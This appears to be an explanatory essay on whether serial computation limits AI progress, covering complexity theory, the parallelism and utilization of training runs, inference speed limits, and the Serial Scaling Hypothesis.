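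P-completeness also concerns the worst case. A circuit of a million gates in a single chain takes a million steps, but a parallel machine can evaluate a million gates arranged in 100 layers of 10,000 in only 100 steps. P-completeness concerns exact answers, too. Linear programming, which companies use to plan production and deliveries, is P-complete, but programs that tolerate a tiny error solve large cases well on graphics processors. The theory can also make parallel machines seem more capable than they are, because it permits more processors than anyone could build. For example, an AI company could not use an NC method that needs a trillion processors for an input of a million items.

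### Is intelligence serial?

The hardware objection assumes that improving AI is largely serial work. The human brain is strong evidence that intelligence in general is not serial, so this assumption probably needs a different defense.

*Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (Feldman and Ballard, 1982) argues that the brain must recognize a face, understand a spoken word or recall a name in about a hundred sequential steps. People do these things within a few hundred milliseconds, and a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. No programmer of the time could have written a face-recognition program of a hundred ordinary instructions, so each step in the brain must involve a vast number of neurons working at once. *Computational Constraints from Biology* (Feldman, 1984) calls the "remarkably small number of sequential time steps" the most obvious constraint that biology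 places on theories of the mind.

Because the argument depends only on timing, it holds whatever the neurons are computing. It also supports Good's guess about an "ultraparallel" machine, since intelligence runs on parallel hardware if the brain is any guide.

However, the 100-step argument covers only quick mental tasks. At 100 steps a second, a mathematician who spends a year of uninterrupted thinking on a proof has time for about 3 billion steps, and later thoughts depend on earlier ones. A defender of the hardware objection could reasonably say that scientific research is more like that year of thinking than like recognizing a face.

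A processor running at 3 billion clock cycles a second goes through as many cycles in one second as the brain has steps in a year. This comparison overstates the computer's advantage, because one step of the brain updates billions of neurons, while a neural network on chips needs many clock cycles to pass a signal through all its layers, which also limits how fast an AI can think. Still, humans do all their serial thinking on components roughly a million times slower than a chip's. So if long chains of thought do limit AI, that limit could be far above the human pace.

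The brain cannot show how much more intelligent a system becomes with more parallel hardware. A brain with twice as many neurons might be much more capable or only slightly more capable, and the number of steps a brain takes to recognize a face does not indicate which.

### Do hard problems defeat added hardware?

Some critics make a broader argument from complexity theory, which applies whether or not the added processors work in parallel. Many important problems become so much harder as they grow that even a huge increase in computing power achieves little. If each extra variable doubles the work, a thousand times as much compute can handle only ten more variables, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. They conclude that superhuman AI would face the same limits as people and could solve only slightly larger problems.

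*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, collects versions of this argument and replies to them. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, gives the most concrete version. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of the mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then solve a design problem twice as hard, but the AI it designed would be only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The new AI would be about 70% as intelligent as its designer, and each later AI would also be less intelligent than the one that designed it.

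Gwern points out that this cannot be right as it stands, since an AI could produce a successor 100% as intelligent as itself by making a copy. Naam's assumption can support a claim about diminishing returns, that each unit of compute yields a smaller gain than the last. In the growth equation for software research, r is ½ if reaching twice the intelligence takes four times the cumulative research effort, and the exponent p is 0 if research labour is proportional to intelligence and nothing is lost by dividing it up. With these values, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. This is not an explosion, but intelligence also doesn't converge to a limit, whereas it does in most versions of the model that Naam presents.

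The general form of the argument has more premises than its supporters usually state. It requires that most tasks facing an intelligent agent belong to very hard classes of problem, and that agents can therefore solve only small cases. It also requires that the best agent solves cases only slightly larger than the next best agent can, and that slightly larger cases bring only slightly larger rewards, which remain small even when added together. Gwern thinks each of these premises is questionable or false.

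The premise about hard classes wrongly equates the worst case with the usual one. The travelling salesman problem, often cited as one that defeats computers, asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Programs have found the exact shortest route for a case with 85,900 cities, and by 2007 had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Theorists have good reason to think that no method can find the shortest route quickly in every case, but a delivery company does not need such a method.

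Agents who face the same limit can also be at very different distances from it. Complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors, such as a thousandfold speedup from better code or special chips. It also ignores how much hardware an agent has, and an AI that can obtain a million times as much can make up for a good deal of diminishing returns. This reply is weaker here than Gwern makes it sound, because the hardware objection rests on doubt that an AI could obtain that hardware quickly.

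The premise about rewards is the weakest. In Gwern's chess example, the 2016 rating of the program Komodo implied a score of about 94% per game against the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his best, which gives it a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Evolution provides another example. A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's 760 million. Each added neuron probably brought less benefit than the one before, but humans still became capable of going to the moon.

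These replies refute the claim that complexity theory rules out an intelligence explosion, but they do much less to show that one will happen. A small advantage can have large consequences in a chess match and still not improve an AI's research ability enough to keep a feedback loop accelerating. Gwern concedes something similar, concluding that deriving a limit on AI from computational resources requires a far more detailed analysis that links algorithms and data to actual capabilities, but an argument that there is no limit requires the same kind of analysis.

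### A presumed limit that fell

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the best-known conjectures about what computers cannot do quickly. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list. Each condition names three of the variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has the value specified for it. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the time needed by any method must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed number c above zero. Theorists used the hypothesis to derive lower limits on the time needed to solve many other problems.

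On 26 October OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the exponential time hypothesis is false. One of its models had found a method whose running time grows roughly as 2^(n × log log n / √(log n)), as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. This exponent grows more slowly than n, so the hypothesis's lower bound of 2^(cn) fails for every fixed c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model had found its core ten days earlier without human input. Both companies produced versions of their proofs that a computer can check line by line.

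Neither the supposed limit nor its removal much affected what people could compute. The new method is useless for solving actual puzzles. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the method just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the techniques in today's solvers. Those solvers had been finding solutions to some puzzles with more than 900,000 variables for over a decade, while nearly everyone in the field believed ETH.

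The refutation also affects theory less than the headlines suggested. As Computational Complexity notes, it provides nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, and the lower limits that theorists derived from the hypothesis may still be true, though the hypothesis no longer supports them.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned total running time, not how well work can be split among processors. Trying every setting of a 3-SAT puzzle takes an enormous amount of work, but a million processors can each try a millionth of the settings. Following a long chain of logic gates takes very little work, but that work can hardly be split at all. The fall of the hypothesis therefore leaves P-complete problems looking as serial as before. It is at most a mild reason to doubt that they are inherently serial, since that belief rests on the same kind of evidence, decades of failure to find a better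 method. The reason is mild because the hypothesis made a much more exact claim than P ≠ NC does, and exact claims are easier to disprove. P ≠ NP, the broader claim behind the hypothesis, has not been disproved.

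## Where training loses efficiency on many chips

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its largest run until then, on more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Under Amdahl's law, if even 0.01% of such a job were serial, 100,000 chips would finish it only about 9,100 times as fast as one chip, and more than 90% of their capacity would go to waste.

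### Why training suits parallel chips

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer consists of multiplying these lists by large tables of numbers, called matrices. The entries in the matrices are the model's parameters, which training adjusts.

Suppose a matrix has 12,288 rows and 49,152 columns, a realistic size for a large model, and the chips process 4 million tokens together. The matrix multiplication produces about 200 billion numbers. Each is a sum of 12,288 products, and no sum depends on any other, so in principle 200 billion processors could each compute one.

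In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the layers and compare the model's predictions with the tokens that came next. They then work backwards through the layers to find how changing each parameter would affect the error. The result, called the gradient, contains one number per parameter, and the chips use it to adjust the parameters before starting the next step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the work at about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two on the way forward and four on the way back. Researchers add up these operations, which they call FLOP, to measure the size of a run.

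Two parts of training remain serial, because each layer needs the output of the layer below it and each step needs the parameters from the previous step.

### How engineers divide a run

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways of dividing the work among chips. Large runs combine several of them.

| Method | What each group of chips holds | What the groups exchange |
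|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and part of the batch | The gradient for every parameter, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of each matrix | Partial sums for every token, at every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Each token's list of numbers, when it moves to the next group's layers |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the "experts", alternative sub-networks within a layer | Each token's list of numbers, when it goes to an expert in another group |

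Tensor parallelism needs the most communication, so engineers usually use it only among chips joined by very fast links. Data parallelism works better over long distances because the groups exchange gradients only once per step, but with a trillion-parameter model each group still receives about two trillion numbers per step. Distance is starting to matter because the industry is developing networks to join data centres in different regions, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*.

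Dividing the work in several ways at once reduces total network traffic. If traffic were the only concern, the best way to divide the work on a cluster 16 times as large would be to cut each matrix into four times as many pieces and use twice as many copies of the model and twice as many groups of layers.

### Where the time goes

Engineers measure the combined losses by utilization:

utilization = useful operations per second / peak operations per second of all the chips

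If a chip could perform 1,000 trillion operations a second and performs 400 trillion that the model needs, its utilization is 40%.

Some of the loss comes from memory. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. To stay busy, the chip therefore has to use each number it fetches many times. If it is multiplying two square matrices of one-byte numbers, each matrix needs roughly 900 rows and columns. Spreading a training run over more chips cuts the matrices into smaller pieces, so this loss tends to grow with the cluster.

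Small models have a similar problem even on a few chips. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, found low utilization for its smallest model on four H100s, because each step involved little arithmetic compared with fixed overhead such as starting programs and synchronizing the chips. Utilization was highest for the middle-sized models and fell again for the largest, which had 6 billion parameters.

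Chips also lose time waiting for each other's results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the communication overhead of one common method at 10–15% on 64 GPUs. It also says that a job on a 512-GPU cluster can run two to three times slower if it is assigned to randomly chosen machines, because the traffic congests the network. Engineers can avoid much of this delay by choosing neighbouring machines and sending data while the chips are still calculating.

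A pipeline has idle time at the start and end of each batch, when some groups of layers have nothing to work on. With p groups and a batch cut into m portions, the idle share in a simple schedule is

idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

When four groups of chips process the batch in one piece, each group is idle 75% of the time. Cutting the batch into 12 portions reduces this to 20%. A schedule published in 2024 removes the idle time by postponing part of the backward calculation until a chip would otherwise be idle. However, it needs at least 2p − 1 portions, where p is the number of groups, and smaller portions make the memory problem worse.

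Failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Meta still kept the run productive more than 90% of the time, because engineers regularly save the model's state and restart from the last copy. Restarts also lower utilization, which in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) was 21% once training was running steadily but averaged 18% when the count included warming up after restarts.

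Other recent reports give similar figures. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish models trained with up to 400 H100s, reports about 19–21%, and *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports about 18% for runs on 1,536 GPUs. These are well below the 46% that Google reported for its PaLM model in 2022 and the 38–43% that Meta reported for Llama 3.

The recent runs used far fewer chips than Meta did or trained much smaller models, so the drop does not show that larger clusters are failing. Chip design probably explains part of it. Between the A100 and the H100, Nvidia roughly tripled the speed of arithmetic but only doubled the speed of memory and of the network between machines. Counting errors can also distort comparisons. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* describes a case in which the training software reported 24.5% but measurements from the chips gave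 15.6%. The leading companies publish little about their efficiency, so the figure for a run like Astra's is uncertain. But even a fall from 40% to 20% would only double the number of chips a company needs.

### When larger batches stop helping

A larger batch lets more chips share each training step and, up to a point, reduces the number of steps needed. The gradient from a batch estimates the direction in which the parameters should move, much as a poll estimates public opinion. Adding examples to a small batch makes this estimate much more accurate, but adding them to a very large batch hardly improves it.

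In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a formula for this, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph restate:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

The noise scale measures how much gradients vary between samples of text. When the batch size equals the noise scale, a training step makes half the progress it would make with an infinitely large batch. A batch ten times larger makes 91% of that progress, so ten times as much data makes the step only 1.8 times as productive. The critical batch size is the size at which these diminishing returns set in. McCandlish and colleagues found that this size grew as a model's predictions improved, and that at a given level of error it did not depend on the model's size.

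Newer measurements link the critical batch size to the amount of training text. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that it grows as a power of the number of tokens, and quotes an earlier formula fitted to a model with 302 million parameters:

critical batch size = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

For 1 trillion tokens, the formula gives a batch of about 10 million tokens, so training takes 100,000 steps. For 100 trillion tokens, it gives a batch of about 87 million tokens and 1.15 million steps. If a formula from such a small model holds at this scale, training on 100 times as much text takes over 11 times as many serial steps.

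Better training methods may allow larger batches. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical size directly and found the same trend in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Because the critical size grows during training, they started with small batches and enlarged them later. This produced a slightly better 1-billion-parameter model than the original run, with 43% fewer steps. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a small model on 10.4 billion tokens with a newer method. The error barely changed between batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens, although the formula would put the critical size at about 1.2 million. The results do not strictly conflict, because papers define the critical size differently, but they suggest that the number of serial steps depends partly on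 the training method.

### How large a three-month run can become

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a training run on H100s could get under these constraints if it had to finish in three months. They assumed 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute. They also assumed that larger models have more layers, and that the critical batch size grows only as the sixth root of training compute. Their simulation searches for the best way to divide each run among the chips, but it leaves out chip failures, so its results are somewhat optimistic. It also assumes that the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so the chips may have to wait for those attempts to finish.

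They found two limits. The first is at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. A larger run needs more chips to finish on time, but the matrices and batches grow more slowly than the number of chips. Each chip's share of a multiplication therefore shrinks until moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

Beyond this point, adding chips still speeds up training, but by less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. On the cube-root estimate, eight times as many chips would run at half the utilization and train four times as fast.

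At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, more chips stop helping at all. This limit comes from latency, the delay before even the smallest calculation or message can finish:

1. A matrix multiplication and the communication that goes with it take at least 9 microseconds, however many chips share the work.
2. A model with 100 layers needs 400 of these operations in sequence for each step, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
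3. Three months therefore allow at most about 2.2 billion steps.
4. With 4 million tokens per step, the run can process about 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model with 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters at 20 tokens each.
5. At six operations per parameter per token, the total is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Today's runs are far from this limit. A run with 1.15 million steps, as in the example of 100 trillion tokens, could take almost seven seconds per step and still finish in three months.

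Both limits depend strongly on the assumptions. Doubling the batch size, or halving the number of layers while making them wider, would roughly quadruple the size of the largest possible run. The table shows where efficiency starts to fall under different assumptions in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations.

| Change | Efficiency starts to fall at |
|---|---|
| None (H100s in groups of eight) | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
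| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Fast links between all chips, not just groups of eight | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both hardware changes | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Critical batch size grows as the cube root of compute | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that making both hardware changes together is perhaps unrealistic, and that the last row is rather optimistic. The newer formula for batch size falls between their baseline and that last row. Under it, the critical batch size grows as compute to the power 0.235 if training text grows as the square root of compute, as their 20-token rule implies. By their simpler equations, this would raise the efficiency threshold roughly tenfold, to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

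Hardware has also moved in the direction that the table shows is better. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model*, OpenAI trained Astra on machines that connect 72 chips by fast links, whereas the baseline uses groups of eight.

### A higher price or a halt?

By Epoch AI's figures, the largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Astra's hardware suggests a run of similar size. If 100,000 chips with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second ran for three months at 20–40% utilization, they would perform about 3.5–7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's efficiency threshold is 40 times the size of Grok 4's run, and their latency limit is 40,000 times. If runs kept growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates they have since 2020, they would reach the efficiency threshold in a little over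 two years and the latency limit in six to seven.

Money is likely to slow that growth before latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices, and the latency limit is 20 times larger, at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Even much smaller runs compete with other uses of the same chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had about 500,000. The researcher said that using so many for months would be "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI also needs chips to serve its users and test new ideas.

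The best models may not need the largest runs either. McCandlish, now at Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). His colleague Jared Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the biggest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most", and guesses that Anthropic's next large run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be less than a tenth of the efficiency threshold.

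Data movement therefore makes growth more expensive for runs of a few months but doesn't stop it. It is a more serious obstacle to shorter runs. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's equations, both limits grow with the square of the training time, so cutting a run from three months to nine days lowers them a hundredfold. Efficiency would then start to fall at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Grok 4 used. A company could still train a model of that size in nine days, but it would need more than ten times as many chips as for a three-month run.

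## How fast a single AI can think

During training, a language model can process every token of a document at once, because the whole text already exists. But when the model writes, it computes a probability for each possible next token, a program picks one, and the model needs that choice before it can start on the token after it. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore normally takes 1,000 passes through all the layers, one after another, regardless of how many chips are available.

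Current AI systems do much of their hard thinking in writing. A model may write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before answering, so its thinking speed depends largely on how fast it generates tokens.

### The memory limit

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Suppose they take up 100 gigabytes, and the memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, the speed that SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives for Nvidia's B200 chip. Then

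time per token = 100 gigabytes / 8,000 gigabytes per second = 12.5 milliseconds

and one chip can write at most 80 tokens a second for one user. The arithmetic hardly matters. If each parameter takes half a byte, 100 gigabytes hold 200 billion parameters, and a token needs about two operations for each of them. At the B200's top speed of 9,000 trillion operations a second, this takes 0.04 milliseconds, so the chip spends over 99% of its time waiting for memory.

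As in training, several chips can share the reading by splitting every matrix, but they then have to exchange results after each multiplication. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, describes the trade-off with a simple formula:

time per token = 4 × L × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + (reading time on one chip) / N

Here N is the number of chips, L is the number of layers, and 4 is the number of matrix multiplications that follow one another in a layer. For the 100-gigabyte model, with 80 layers, the formula gives:

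| Chips | Reading | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | 0 | 80 |
| 4 | 3.1 ms | 0.6 ms | 266 |
| 12 | 1.0 ms | 1.6 ms | 382 |
| 64 | 0.2 ms | 4.5 ms | 214 |
| 400 | 0.03 ms | 12.2 ms | 82 |

A model runs fastest on about twelve chips, which are less than five times as fast as one. The formula exaggerates the slowdown beyond that number, since engineers would connect hundreds of chips in a more efficient pattern. But Cerebras (2026), a maker of specialized AI chips, also describes a point beyond which more hardware makes a model slower.

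On Nvidia's older H100 chips, Erdil's formula gives a maximum of 966 tokens a second for a model with 8 billion parameters, 234 for one with 70 billion, and 56 for GPT-4, whose design is taken from an outside account. For large models, reducing delays helps more than speeding up memory. Making memory ten times faster lets the model write only about 2.2 times as fast, while cutting delays to a tenth lets it write 4.6 times as fast.

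### Why cheap answers are slow

Once a chip has fetched a matrix, it can use that matrix for many users at once. In the B200 example, about 280 users could share each fetch before the arithmetic took as long as the fetch, and the cost per token would fall greatly.

In practice each user's answer slows down well before that. Traffic between chips grows with the number of users. The model also stores numbers for every earlier token in a conversation and has to read them again for each new token. Users with different conversations cannot share these numbers. By Erdil's formula, a conversation of 100,000 tokens with Llama 3 70B adds about 33 gigabytes to the 140 gigabytes of parameters. Such lengths are now common. In a set of coding and office tasks that NVIDIA (2026) describes, the median conversation grew from about 30,000 tokens at the model's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th.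 An AI therefore tends to slow down when it thinks for a long time without removing earlier tokens.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results from November 2026 tests of Nvidia's Vera Rubin machines. With five requests at a time, each user got 161 tokens a second. With 1,536 requests, each got 32, but total output was 61 times higher. A company with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to choose between running a few fast AIs and many slow ones.

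Customers pay much more for faster output. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 ran at about 2.5 times the standard speed of 68 tokens a second. Willison (2026) put its cost at six times the normal price.

### Ways round the limit

One remedy is to make part of the writing parallel again. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, as it would in training. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. If each guess has an independent 80% chance of being right, a draft of four tokens yields an average of 3.4 tokens per pass and a draft of eight yields 4.3, but the average can't exceed five however long the draft is. NVIDIA used a version of this method for one of the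 models in its November tests. The method probably helps least with the most original thinking, where a small model's guesses are most often wrong.

Engineers can also build models that use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. These models divide many of their parameters into groups called experts. If a model has 32 times as many experts as it uses per token, the chips need to read only 3% of the experts' parameters to produce a single user's token. The advantage shrinks when many users share the chips, because different users' tokens need different experts. With 100 users, each pass uses about 96% of the experts if they are assigned to tokens at random.

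The most radical remedy is to put the memory on the chip itself. Manufacturers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips, but Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one chip. Its WSE-3 chip has 44 gigabytes of memory that delivers 21 petabytes a second, about 2,600 times the B200's rate, so the chip could in principle read everything it holds in two microseconds. But its capacity is limited, so a model with a terabyte of parameters needs at least 23 wafers, each holding some of the layers and passing its results to the next.

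On Cerebras's chips, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times its standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, which is 23 times the median for GPU-based services. A newer machine, the CS-4, doubles the speed per user by raising power and clock frequency, according to *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026). Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reports that it ran the much smaller GPT-OSS-120B at more than 4,400 tokens a second. Cerebras (2026) expects more than 1,000 tokens a second for models above 10 trillion parameters, but this is an extrapolation.

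Ordinary GPUs have improved too. Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model passing that speed on a standard server with eight GPUs. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that a single session had reached only 596 tokens a second on the same Nvidia rack about a month before. Since the rack had not changed, better software probably explains most of the gain. A limit calculated for one model on one generation of chips is a poor guide to what engineers can reach two years later.

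### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Hard thinking may depend on writing one token at a time. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that progress in reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. In their example, several people could share the work of solving an easy Sudoku, but they could hardly do so with a hard one, because each blank depends on others.

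A network with 100 layers performs the same number of serial steps for every token, whether the question is easy or hard. Widening the layers adds work to each step but doesn't add steps. Theorists have proved that, in one pass, networks of fixed depth can solve only problems that a parallel circuit can solve in a constant number of steps, however long the input. The proof assumes that the networks' numbers have limited precision and that their width grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A shallow network can sometimes replace a deep one, but it may have to be exponentially wider.

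Written reasoning avoids this limit because every token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. By writing a thousand tokens, the 100-layer model can run through up to 100,000 layers in sequence. To work through a chain of 5,000 logic gates, for instance, the model can write down each gate's output and use it to work out the next.

Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC, a class that contains the same problems as NC. Their argument therefore depends on the unproved assumption that P is larger than NC. If that assumption is true, there is a good case for their physical examples. Collisions between idealized billiard balls can carry out any computation, so no general method for predicting where the balls end up can skip many of the steps.

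For decision problems, Liu and colleagues prove that some specially constructed cases have no nearly optimal strategy that a parallel method could carry out. Their argument about mathematics is weaker. They compare a school problem to a circuit of arithmetic operations, each using earlier results, and note that evaluating such circuits is P-complete. But that theorem is about problems of unlimited length. It does not apply to a school problem, which may have only five or ten steps, few enough for a deep network to complete in one pass.

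They also acknowledge the usual caveats about P-completeness, which concern worst cases and approximate answers. They add that for problems harder than those in P, the amount of computation matters more than the order in which it is done. Searching for a mathematical proof may often be like this. Checking each step of a finished proof is easy, but finding the proof can mean trying a vast number of approaches, which many processors can do at once.

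Some experiments support the hypothesis. In one that Liu and colleagues cite, a network with 8 layers of width 256 controlled a simulated humanoid body better than one with 4 layers of width 4,096. But depth also changes how well a network learns, so the result does not show how much the extra serial steps helped.

Liu and colleagues' main new theorem concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it into an answer over many rounds. Because these models can refine many tokens at the same time, they seem to avoid the slowness of writing one token after another. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network doing the refining has fixed depth, the model cannot solve any problem that constant-depth circuits cannot, even with infinitely many rounds. Roughly, the process settles so quickly that a fixed number of rounds gets close enough to the final answer. In one experiment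 they cite, a diffusion language model predicted text about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024.

The theorem applies only to answers of limited complexity, such as a single token, and not when the space of answers grows with the problem. It also requires a network trained well on the standard diffusion objective. A diffusion model that writes a long argument in blocks, each building on the last, could still gain serial steps from its own text, but it would have to finish each block before starting the next.

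### One long chain or many short ones

With a fixed number of tokens per question, a company can let a model reason once at length, or run it many times and take the most common answer. Liu and colleagues report a 2025 comparison by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck in which, for the same number of tokens, longer reasoning consistently beat this kind of majority vote across four sets of mathematics problems. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues also compared the two methods in 2025, using doctoral-level science questions. Accuracy kept rising with longer reasoning until the model ran out of room for more text, but levelled off with voting.

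The gains from voting level off because more votes only make a model's most common answer more likely to win. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a thousand votes will almost always choose the wrong one.

When a program can check the answers, as it can with a formal proof or many pieces of code, one correct attempt is enough. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Even if the chance per attempt is only 1%, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing one.

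Running many attempts in parallel stops working when each attempt has almost no chance of success, as can happen with long chains of dependent steps. Liu and colleagues note that a parallel computer could guess a whole chain of events and then check every link at once, but that the number of guesses it needs grows exponentially with the chain's length. If each link has a 50% chance of being right, a chain of 10 links takes about 1,000 guesses and a chain of 50 takes about 10¹⁵.

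Comparing the two methods by token count alone also ignores time. Ten attempts run in parallel can finish almost as soon as one, while a chain of reasoning ten times as long takes at least ten times as long to write. Parallel attempts also use less hardware time per token, because they can share each reading of the parameters. The 2025 results therefore favour long reasoning when tokens are scarce and nobody can check the answers, but many attempts may well be better when time is scarce and checking is easy.

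### Thinking thousands of times faster than people

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens a second. By that crude standard, a model that generates 68 tokens a second already thinks about 20 times as fast as a person talks. A model at 1,000 tokens a second thinks about 300 times as fast, and GPT-OSS-120B on the CS-4 about 1,300 times as fast. These ratios do not measure how quickly people or models solve problems, because much human thought is not verbal and a token of a model's reasoning may achieve less than a token of an expert's.

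A large model that thought 3,000 times as fast as people talk would write 10,000 tokens a second, or one every 0.1 milliseconds. If it had 100 layers with four consecutive matrix multiplications in each, every multiplication and the communication after it would have to finish in 0.25 microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed a minimum of about 9 microseconds for H100s. Guessing several tokens ahead could relax the requirement to about one microsecond. That is still demanding, but progress in 2026 makes it hard to rule out.

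A millionfold speed advantage would leave less than a nanosecond for each matrix multiplication, or about two clock cycles on a 3-gigahertz processor, which is far too little for a large matrix. A model with fewer layers would generate each token faster, but if the Serial Scaling Hypothesis is right, it would need more tokens to solve the same hard problem.

Even a modest gain in an AI's thinking speed does not speed up its work by the same factor. On a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks, Cerebras found that the Ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard one, although it can write up to 14 times as fast. If it wrote 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that the standard version spent about 12% of its time on things other than writing, such as waiting for tools. Even if writing took no time at all, the AI would then finish these tasks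 less than nine times as fast as the standard version.

A fast AI can still make good use of such waits. At 1,000 tokens a second, it could write 3.6 million tokens of reasoning during a one-hour experiment. A person talking without a break would need more than twelve days to say that much.

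## Whether AI research can be done in parallel

Running chips in parallel can speed up a single AI only to a limited extent, but it allows many AIs to run at once. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that a company with enough chips to train a leading model could then probably use those chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If those copies could do AI research, the rate of progress would depend on how well the research could be divided among them.

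Research is harder to do in parallel than manufacturing. A company that builds a second, identical factory doubles its output. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding a second research team may not double the number of discoveries, because both teams may make the same one, and repeating a discovery is worth almost nothing.

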